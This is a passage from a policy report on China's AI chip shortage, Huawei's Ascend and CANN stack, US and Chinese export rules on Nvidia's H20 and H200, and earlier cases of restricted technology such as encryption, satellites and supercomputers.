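| About 4% | Huawei's installed computing power | All AI computing power installed worldwide | Late 2025 |

The forecast comes from McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its generous case assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 6.75 million. Huawei would then produce about 30 percent as many chips but 4 percent as much computing power, so an average Huawei chip would have

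0.04 / 0.30 ≈ 13%

of the computing power of an average Nvidia chip. In the middle case, Huawei makes 1 million chips and the share falls below 3 percent. McGuire expects it to drop to between 1 and 2 percent in 2027, as Nvidia's chips improve faster.

Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, so Chinese suppliers can lead at home while producing very little by world standards. Chi and Xu put shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 2 million AI accelerators. If half were Chinese, domestic makers shipped about a million. 硬件小课堂 cites a UBS estimate of 1.7 million Chinese chips for all of 2025 and a forecast of more than 10 million for 2030. The 2025 figure is far above McGuire's middle estimate of 400,000 for Huawei that year, partly because UBS counts other makers and possibly weaker chips.

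A share of sales also exaggerates how much of China's computing power comes from Chinese chips. Suppose that half the chips sold are Chinese and each is 60 percent as powerful as an imported one. Chinese chips then supply

(50 × 0.6) / (50 × 0.6 + 50) = 37.5%

of the new computing power. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore do not count as Chinese sales at all, though labs can use them to train their best models.

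McGuire made the forecast a year ago while arguing for keeping export controls. It also relies on BIS's measure, total processing performance, which gives less weight to calculations with shorter numbers. By that measure, the Ascend 950 is weaker than the older 910C. But the 950 can compute with the shorter 8-bit numbers that many labs now use in training, so a lab may get more useful work from it than its score indicates, though not nearly enough to close a gap of 25 to 1.

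### Four stacks instead of one

Li names Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon alongside Huawei as chipmakers with a growing role in the Chinese market. Moore Threads, Biren and others compete with them. Most have their own platforms in place of CUDA:

| Company | Chips | Software platform |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend | CANN |
| Alibaba's T-Head | Zhenwu | SAIL |
| Moore Threads | MTT GPUs | MUSA |
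| Cambricon | MLU | NeuWare |

Chinese AI chips differ in design. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, describes a debate over whether to build general-purpose GPUs or chips specialised for AI. Moore Threads makes GPUs that resemble Nvidia's, which makes CUDA code easier to convert. Huawei and Cambricon chose more specialised designs. A kernel written in Huawei's AscendC will not run on a Cambricon chip, which has its own kernel language.

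A lab with 30 tuned kernels would have to maintain 120 versions to support all four platforms equally well, and retest them after each software update. Fragmentation also weakens the cycle that made CUDA strong. In the earlier example of lock-in, each user added half a point to a platform's value. Forty users on one platform would add 20 points, but if they split evenly between four, each platform would gain only 5.

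Shortages encourage this division, because a company that cannot get enough Ascend chips has to buy from other suppliers. Analysts quoted in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) say ByteDance's spending could benefit several second-tier chipmakers, with Iluvatar CoreX best placed. Buying from many suppliers gives ByteDance more computing power but also more software to support.

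Chinese companies have tried to agree on common interfaces. In summer 2025, Huawei, Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads and others formed the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance. Tom's Hardware describes its aim as common model formats, definitions of operations and framework interfaces, so that developers could write a PyTorch model once and run it on any member's chip. The chips were too different for the companies to share much of the software below that level.

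Open-source projects have since produced clearer results than the alliance. Huawei gave vLLM, a popular program for running language models, a plug-in mechanism that other chipmakers can also use. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 makers, and Chi and Xu report that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. More than ten chipmakers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release.

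These projects make models run on more chips, though not necessarily at full speed. They have done more for running models than for training them. China Telecom used Huawei's chips and framework throughout and adjusted Xing4.1's design to suit them. The changes that sped up training on Ascend could be useless on a chip from Cambricon or T-Head.

### Use outside China

Chinese software has spread abroad more easily than Chinese chips. CANN's published code is available to developers everywhere. *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026) reports that T-Head opened its whole SAIL stack to international developers in July 2026 and said they could adapt it to common frameworks in under seven days. But most of that software is of little use without the matching chips.

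In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese chipmakers had too few chips even for customers at home. Foreign buyers also face legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate its export rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

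Foreign companies can use Chinese models without adopting a Chinese stack. DeepInfer, for example, supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as the Ascend 950. A company in Europe or the Gulf could run DeepSeek's model with DeepSeek's software and remain an Nvidia customer.

### Software or chips: which is the tighter limit?

For running models, chip supply is now a tighter limit than software. Yicai reports that a DeepSeek attention kernel, updated in late November, reached up to 425 trillion operations per second on an Ascend 950, or 98.5 percent of the chip's peak. The implied peak is about 431 trillion, less than half that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Better code could make this kernel only slightly faster. Results from CANN Bench suggest that other kernels have more room for improvement.

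US and allied equipment restrictions have limited Huawei's processor production by keeping SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the manufacturing technology TSMC used for Nvidia's A100 in 2020. Memory shortages have limited Huawei's output even more. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of high-bandwidth memory. Each 910C uses two dies, so the dies would have been enough for up to 750,000 chips.

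Manufacturing defects make the software harder to write too. Shan and Patel explain that only some of Huawei's Ascend 950 dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells several variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They tested a chip that appeared to have 56 cores for general arithmetic. A memory test took 182 nanoseconds when they split it into 56 parts, but 391 when they split it into 64, probably because the last eight parts had to wait for a second round. A kernel tuned for a 64-core chip could therefore run poorly on this one.

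Better software cannot make up for China's nationwide chip shortage. Even if it doubled the useful work done by every Huawei chip, Huawei's output would rise only from 4 to 8 percent of Nvidia's. A single favoured lab could still get enough chips, because a cluster of 50,000, the size of Meituan's, would use only 5 percent of the one million Huawei chips in McGuire's middle estimate for 2026. China could therefore supply a few large training runs long before it could replace Nvidia for everyone.

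Software may still be the tighter limit for those runs. DeepSeek reportedly had access to Ascend chips in 2025 but could not train reliably on them. China Telecom's and Meituan's runs suggest that the stack has improved since then, but neither company has shown how often its run failed or how much computing time it lost. Reducing such failures takes practice on large clusters, and the chips used for that practice cannot serve paying users at the same time.

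## Does selling chips keep a rival dependent, or does restriction drive it away?

China's shortage of chips gives its AI labs a strong reason to keep buying from Nvidia. People in Washington have disagreed since 2022 about whether to let them. Supporters of sales argue that every Nvidia chip sold to China keeps developers there on CUDA and away from Huawei. Opponents argue that the sales give China computing power and give the United States very little control. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also restricted purchases, so Nvidia needs permission from both governments.

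### Permission from two governments

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 | – |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to the H800 | – |
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20 | – |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15 percent of the revenue | Questions Nvidia about backdoors and discourages purchases |
| September 2025 | – | Tells large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips |
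| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow the H200, for 25 percent of each sale | Holds up imports |
| July–August 2026 | – | Allows limited purchases of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies | – |

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. McGuire calculates it has more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum US rules then allowed. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy it, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. But every purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, and that month Nvidia's finance chief said the H200 had not yet earned the company anything in China.

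In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, reports that the companies could use the H200s only for training and would have to run finished models on Chinese chips.

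ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. Their American licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wants companies to keep most of those chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. If all ten or so licence holders have the same allowance, the first 20,000 chips were about 2 percent of the total Washington would allow. Nvidia was reportedly holding another 500,000 that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

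### The case for selling

Huang has long argued that export controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes his warning against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". Two days later, he told the Senate that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

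Some US officials have described dependence as a goal. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Dependence would grow through the same cycle that made CUDA strong. A Chinese lab with Nvidia chips writes and shares code for CUDA, and Huawei loses a customer who might have found faults in its CANN software. DeepSeek, for example, published DeepGEMM and FlashMLA for Nvidia chips long before it released versions for Huawei's Ascend chips.

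Sales to China also pay for research. China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, and in May 2025 Huang valued the country's AI market at $50 billion. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, uses an economic model to argue that losing Chinese customers would reduce American chipmakers' revenue and therefore their research spending.

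There is good evidence that controls cost American suppliers money. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that affected suppliers stopped selling to Chinese customers, struggled to find new ones, and lost $130 billion in market value. Nvidia loses less than most suppliers as long as a shortage lets it sell the chips elsewhere. The effect on research is less clear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty firms by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation.

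The 5G comparison is weaker than the argument about revenue. Huawei became a leading maker of 5G equipment while it could still buy American chips freely, before the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. Access to American components didn't stop Huawei from becoming a rival in the systems that used them.

### Is a chip like a generator?

Writing in Just Security, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, reject the addiction argument. They compare a chip to a generator, which its maker sells once, whereas a power company can raise prices or cut off supply at any time. A Chinese developer can run Chinese software on an American chip, combine it with Chinese chips, or replace it when something better is available. The researchers expect Beijing to keep building its own industry whatever Washington sells, and to use the imported chips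 to make progress on AI in the meantime.

Huang's testimony supports the point about control after a sale. He had previously said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Over nearly twelve hours of questioning on 1 December, he largely answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that some chips had ended up in China.

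But the comparison understates how soon an AI lab needs more chips. McGuire puts the growth in computing power for a frontier training run at 4.2 times a year. If a lab has just enough chips for a frontier run today and buys no more, then after one year it has

1 / 4.2 ≈ 24%

of what it needs, and after two years about 6 percent. A generator's owner can run the same factory for decades, while a frontier lab has to come back to its supplier every year. Stopping sales would therefore hurt such a lab fairly quickly, although it could still use the models it had already trained.

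The computing power the lab needs each year doesn't have to come from Nvidia. Growing demand keeps China dependent on American chips only for as long as Chinese factories cannot supply enough. It also makes that dependence harder for Washington to maintain, because keeping a Chinese lab at the frontier on CUDA would require the United States to sell it about four times as much computing power each year as the year before, unless better algorithms or slower growth reduced the need.

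McGuire objects to H200 sales mainly because of the computing power they would give China. Three million H200s in 2026 would provide more than China's own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028. If four large companies split the chips equally and each built a single data centre, each centre would be almost three times the size of the largest one operating in December 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the same side in July 2026: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

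Actual sales have been far smaller than in McGuire's scenario. The first 20,000 chips were less than 1 percent of three million. Even 200,000 would matter, though. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If an Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well, as DeepSeek's researchers estimated, 200,000 H200s equal

200,000 / 0.6 ≈ 333,000

Ascend 910Cs, or about a third of the one million chips that McGuire's middle case assumes Huawei will make in 2026.

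Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia profits from selling chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller accuses frontier AI labs of supporting controls to protect themselves from competition. That is a reason to check the labs' claims about computing power, which readers can do without trusting Anthropic because McGuire's estimates come from public chip specifications and production forecasts.

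### Renting computing power instead

The CNAS researchers suggest selling access to computing power and AI models instead of chips. A cloud company keeps the chips and can end a customer's access within minutes. It could also monitor the customer's work with a classifier such as Rahman and Tajdari's. The researchers mention influence and revenue rather than safety, but oversight also needs a continuing relationship with the customer.

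American policy moved the other way with the remote access rule of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China either, and China's own rules make it hard for a foreign company to offer a chatbot to the public there.

A lab can train a dangerous or military model on rented computing power and download the finished weights before anyone closes its account. Renting chips instead of selling them gives the United States a way to notice this sooner and stop the next training run. Whether that benefit justifies providing the computing power depends on how closely cloud companies monitor their customers, and so far they have had little commercial reason to do so.

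### Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips more than Beijing does

The addiction argument depends on Chinese developers deciding which chips to buy. Many would probably choose Nvidia, since companies requested more than 400,000 H200s even though Chinese chips were improving. The Chinese government then approved fewer than half. The burden of switching away from CUDA falls mostly on companies, while the benefits of a domestic chip industry matter more to the state. ByteDance can therefore be strongly locked in to CUDA without the US gaining much influence over the Chinese government.

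McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. If so, China should have started importing the H200 soon after Washington offered it, but almost none reached the mainland for about eight months. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the delay fits better with its stated worries that a flood of American chips would hurt domestic chipmakers and create a security risk.

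Lutnick's public talk of addiction may also have worked against the policy. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that the remarks contributed to their campaign against the H20. In the model of coercion described earlier, a country that expects a supplier to exploit its dependence has reason to limit that dependence, and Lutnick had said publicly that dependence was the purpose of the sale.

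Beijing's conditions for the H200 show how a government can buy chips while limiting lock-in. Chinese chips already run finished models well, so the conditions reserve that growing market for them and allow Nvidia chips only for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who expect this to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remains the goal. Training code also depends most on CUDA, so the policy leaves Chinese labs partly dependent on it, but Beijing can reduce the quota whenever domestic chips improve.

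Dependence also requires the buyer to expect supply to continue. The US government changed course three times in 2025. In December 2026, Republican Tim Scott said at the Senate hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's transcript. A Chinese lab planning a cluster for the next five years could not safely assume that American chips would be available to expand it.

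### What China planned before 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2014 it set up a national semiconductor investment fund, known as the Big Fund. The 2015 industrial plan "Made in China 2025" aimed for China to produce 70 percent of its core components and materials by 2025. Huawei also launched Ascend and CANN before the United States added it to the Entity List.

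| Fund | Year | Size in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | 2014 | 139 billion |
| Big Fund II | 2019 | 204 billion |
| Big Fund III | 2024 | 344 billion |

Fund size grew by 47 percent from the first fund to the second and by 69 percent from the second to the third. The larger second increase is consistent with the 2022 controls adding urgency, but three funds are too few to separate the effect of the controls from that of rising costs or the AI boom. The 2019 fund also doesn't show what spending would have been without American restrictions, because the United States had already restricted the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei by then. Mueller blames American pressure for building the rival that Washington fears, but also describes the 2024 fund, worth about $47 billion, as the latest step in a longer push for self-sufficiency.

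The controls seem to have changed chip buyers' behaviour more than chipmakers'. Huawei already had chips and software in 2018, but China's leading labs stayed with Nvidia. As long as Nvidia could legally sell substitutes such as the H800 or the H20, the controls left these labs with slower chips but still using CUDA.

In 2025, first Washington and then Beijing acted against the H20. Huang later told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. American policy caused the loss in the first months, but Beijing was the main obstacle to sales for most of the following year, when Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell the H20 and then the H200. The earlier bans may still have contributed by convincing Beijing that American supply was unreliable, but nobody can observe how China would have behaved without them.

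The controls also leaked, which makes their effect harder to judge. McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of Huawei's apparent success at replacing foreign technology depended on a foreign manufacturer.

### How earlier controls affected Chinese firms

The clearest evidence that restriction can encourage domestic innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that limited sales to China of certain civilian products with military uses. A draft of the rule listed 77 product categories, and officials later removed 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only products from the 18 removed categories, before and after the rule.

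Firms affected by the rule cut their imports of the controlled products from the United States by 89.5 percent. Other suppliers did not make up the difference, and the firms' total imports of these products fell by 55.4 percent. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to earlier levels, while their sales fell by 3.4 percent.

The response was more concentrated among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, whose patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 percent. That is an increase of about 0.07 applications per firm a year from a starting point of about 0.02, or roughly 90 extra applications a year across the 1,321 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule, and those records may omit firms that had tried to replace American products and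 failed.

The study ends in 2013, before the Big Fund and "Made in China 2025", so those programmes cannot explain its results. But when Liu and colleagues matched affected firms more closely with similar ones, the rise in patents remained while the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method, using a smaller sample, gave similar but less certain estimates.

Studies of the Entity List, which blocks a far wider range of American goods, find heavier damage. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed firms with similar firms that the United States had not listed or listed only later. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on the firms' solvency ratio, a measure of whether they can pay their debts.

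Albertson and colleagues had enough data for only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms. They also could not see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new company under another name, which would make the losses look larger than they were. The average may not describe the biggest targets well. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business, but by 2024 revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 level.

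Researchers disagree about whether firms innovate more after being put on the Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised research spending relative to firm size by 16.58 percent the next year, partly through government subsidies, but had little effect, or a negative one, on what the research produced. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that listed firms produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers that found more innovation after listing.

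The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A subsidy can raise a firm's research budget without producing a useful invention, and a firm can file more patents to please officials. In Cao and colleagues' study, firms that already had many patents, or worked in fields where China was close to the United States, lost less. This detail may matter most for AI chips, because it suggests that controls would delay Huawei's software less than its chip manufacturing, where China is further behind.

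American influence also seems to shrink in the fields the United States restricts. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell 12 to 40 percent in those fields compared with others. Companies usually seek patents where they expect to do business, so the fall supports Huang's warning that restrictions reduce the American presence in China.

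None of these studies covers AI chips after 2022, and a patent does not show that a supplier can equip a working data centre. Together, the studies still make it likely that restrictions speed up replacement, by giving Chinese suppliers customers who cannot buy elsewhere, and that the firms cut off suffer real harm for years. Both effects are visible in AI, where CANN has gained DeepSeek as a partner while Chinese labs remain short of computing power.

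### Three aims that need different policies

People who argue about chip sales often want different things. Some want to deny China computing power, while others want to keep Nvidia's market share and the revenue and developers that come with it. A safety regulator would want to keep a way to observe or limit dangerous AI development.

| Policy | Denies computing power | Keeps market share | Keeps a point of oversight |
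|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the best chips freely | No | Yes, as far as Beijing allows | Hardly |
| Sell weaker chips | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
| Sell only chips that report their location | No | Less, because Beijing fears backdoors | Location and identity |
| Rent out computing power under supervision | No, but the provider can stop it | Yes, through the cloud companies | Yes, for rented chips |
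| Ban both sales and rentals | Yes, apart from smuggling | No | No |

Market share does not by itself provide oversight, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve Chinese developers using CUDA. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in China tomorrow, its market share would recover and many developers would keep writing CUDA code, but neither Nvidia nor the US government would learn what those chips were training. They would need signed reports from the chips, which Beijing would probably resist. A regulator who supported sales for the sake of oversight would have to secure the reporting conditions before the sale, while the buyer still needed the chips.

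Denial conflicts more directly with oversight, because the fewer American chips a lab uses, the less an American supplier can observe or withhold. A government may reasonably accept that loss if it thinks a shortage of computing power would reduce the danger more than monitoring would. The case for denial is stronger for large training runs than for small models, which a lab can train on chips it already has.

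The remote access rule allows a compromise because BIS considers each licence application individually. BIS could approve the rental of a limited amount of computing power on condition that the data centre reports large training runs. China would get less than it wanted, Nvidia would keep some customers, and a regulator would gain information that a chip sale does not provide. This would work only if Chinese labs preferred those terms to using Ascend chips at home and their government let them accept.

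## What happened in earlier cases of restricted technology?

American companies led the world in encryption software, commercial satellites, supercomputer processors, phone software and chip design software when the US government restricted access to each. Foreign customers looked for replacements, with very different results. The useful points of comparison with CUDA are what the government withheld, what substitutes already existed, how long replacement took, how good the replacement was, where it spread, and what the United States could no longer see or influence afterwards.

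### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but export rules generally held them to 40-bit keys, and later to 56-bit ones. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in

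2⁴⁰ / (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12 seconds,

and every 56-bit key in about nine days. The 128-bit keys on sale in the United States were far out of its reach.

Under US rules issued in 1996, a company could export encryption of any strength after a one-time review if the product included key recovery, a means for the authorities to obtain the key. The government hoped this would spread key recovery to products sold in the United States too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want the cost of making separate domestic and export versions. Of the five cases, this comes closest to attaching an oversight feature to CUDA, because the government was using the popularity of American software to spread a function that many users did not want.

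Foreign companies could compete without American help because researchers had published the main encryption methods. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries about a year and a half earlier. Of the 805, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the researchers judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

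The survey doesn't show that the export rules caused this growth. Internet use was rising quickly, and the team probably found some older products that earlier searches had missed. An industry-backed group that opposed the controls paid for part of the work. Only about a fifth of the products definitely used strong encryption. Many of the others therefore competed with software that American companies could often export anyway.

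The German company Brokat is better evidence. It started in 1994 and sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American web browsers. Four years later it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but it gave Brokat a way to sell banks its other products. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers that US export rules had limited to 40 bits, so its customers kept the browser and replaced only the encryption.

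Key recovery also damaged trust in products that didn't have it. Hoffman and colleagues quote a presidential advisory committee, which found that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption contained a back door. Nvidia faced similar suspicion over the H20 in 2025, when a kill switch was only a proposal.

In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its limits on encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, still required a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* credits the 1999 survey with arguably helping to change the rules. A federal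 appeals court had also ruled in 1999 that encryption source code could be protected speech.

The US government could no longer keep encryption weak abroad, but it still learned what American companies were exporting. No separate foreign system lasted. American browsers soon offered strong encryption everywhere, and Brokat filed for insolvency in 2001, during the dot-com crash. In 2000 the US standards agency chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard, which companies on both sides of the Atlantic then adopted. The weakened versions outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on export-grade encryption.

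### Satellites from 1999

Two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, took part in the investigations. US authorities concluded that the companies had shared information that could help China's missile programme, and fined them heavily. Congress responded in 1998 by moving commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, with effect from March 1999. American makers of satellites and components could still sell to allies, but they needed a State Department licence. A French satellite with a controlled American part therefore needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket.

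The American share of satellite orders fell almost at once. US manufacturers had won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to an industry speaker quoted by Satellite Today (2000). For all of 2000, Flight International reported 13 American orders and 16 European ones, a 45 percent American share. With so few orders, chance matters a lot. If three of the European orders had gone to American companies, the American share would have been 55 percent.

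The French manufacturer Alcatel gained the most. From 2002 it marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts under American control. The Space Review estimates that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. It also estimates American losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion and attributes them mainly to ITAR. The State Department disagreed at the time, saying that tougher competition and technical faults in American satellites were also to blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

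Later figures support the State Department's view. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) shows that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05, a decline that critics of ITAR often cited. But the share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. Congress had by then agreed to move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department, but the change took effect only in November 2014.

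The choice of starting point also makes the fall hard to interpret. Revenue figures include a satellite in the year it launches, usually at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites behind the 63 percent were ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The later fall followed the bankruptcies of the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar and the dot-com crash, which hit telecommunications. Orders change sooner than revenue, and their drop in 2000 suggests that the new rules did some damage, but that damage did not last.

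State Department investigators found that the Spacebus 4000, the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite, had always contained controlled parts. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex, had failed to get licences. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over the product from Alcatel, had abandoned the ITAR-free line by 2013. The line's main attraction had been the option of a cheap Chinese launch, which most satellite buyers did not need.

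European manufacturers still reduced their use of American parts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes companies such as Alcatel slowly designing them out, which left Washington with fewer foreign projects to approve. The United States also lost its presence at Chinese launch sites, where guards had protected American satellites until lift-off. China built its own communications satellites and launched them for Nigeria in 2007 and Venezuela in 2008, though it had military and commercial reasons to do so even without any American rule.

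### Chinese supercomputers and Intel's processors

China's Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel processors, was the fastest computer in the world from 2013 to 2015. In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the military university that developed it and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that the US government believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine had a role in nuclear explosive activities. The government then refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

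Sixteen months after the listing, the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine in Wuxi with Chinese processors, took first place in the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge system of equations. It reached 93 petaflops, or 93 thousand trillion operations per second, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Opponents of export controls often present TaihuLight as the result of the refusal.

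The dates don't support this. The Wuxi centre was not on the 2015 list, and an earlier Sunway machine, BlueLight, had been running on Chinese processors since September 2011, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sunway BlueLight Supercomputer in Operation* (2012). *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that programmers began preparing software on a pilot system about a year before the paper described the finished machine. The pilot must therefore have existed within months of the refusal, which is too little time to design a 260-core processor. Feldman's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016) concluded that the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's schedule.

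The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a fairer measure of how long replacement took. Feldman thought Intel's chips would have brought it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Its developers designed their own accelerator instead, and the upgraded machine entered the TOP500 in June 2018 at 61 petaflops. The refusal therefore probably delayed the upgrade by more than two years.

TaihuLight was also hard to use, despite its ranking. It came with a version of Linux, compilers for C, C++ and Fortran, mathematical libraries and a tool for spreading work across the chip. Each processor had four management cores and 256 simpler computing cores. Existing programs could usually run without changes, but slowly and only on the management cores. *International HPC Activities*, a talk by TOP500 co-founder Dongarra, describes the work needed to use the computing cores. Ten people expanded a climate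 model from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000, although Fu and colleagues relied mainly on automatic translation tools for this work. A program that simulates how materials form crystals grew from 12,000 lines to 20,000.

In September 2016 TaihuLight was running 35 applications, and six of them could use the whole machine. Programs that read a lot of data had a further problem. Each processor could carry out 3.06 trillion operations a second but fetch only 136.5 billion bytes from memory, so a program had to perform about

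3,060 / 136.5 ≈ 22 operations

on every byte to keep the chip busy. Intel's comparable chip needed about seven. On a test that resembles ordinary scientific work more closely, TaihuLight reached only 0.3 percent of its maximum speed. Three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, still used TaihuLight, so expert teams could do serious science on it.

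The refusal had a clearer effect on China's later plans. Dongarra summed up the new attitude as "anything but from the US" and noted that the next five-year plan called for a much faster machine without American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added the supercomputer maker Sugon and a military-owned institute in Wuxi to the Entity List, and named both among the leaders of the effort to build that machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) later added the Wuxi and Shenzhen supercomputing centres and the companies that designed Sunway's chips.

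China then stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates this to about 2021, while The Express Tribune (2026) gives 2023. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that the reason was worsening relations with the United States. Outsiders learned of at least two of the unlisted machines from scientific papers. China had a third of the 500 listed systems in June 2016 and 18 in November 2026, and part of that fall reflects secrecy rather than a loss of computing power. American officials thus lost most of a free, regular source of information about Chinese supercomputers.

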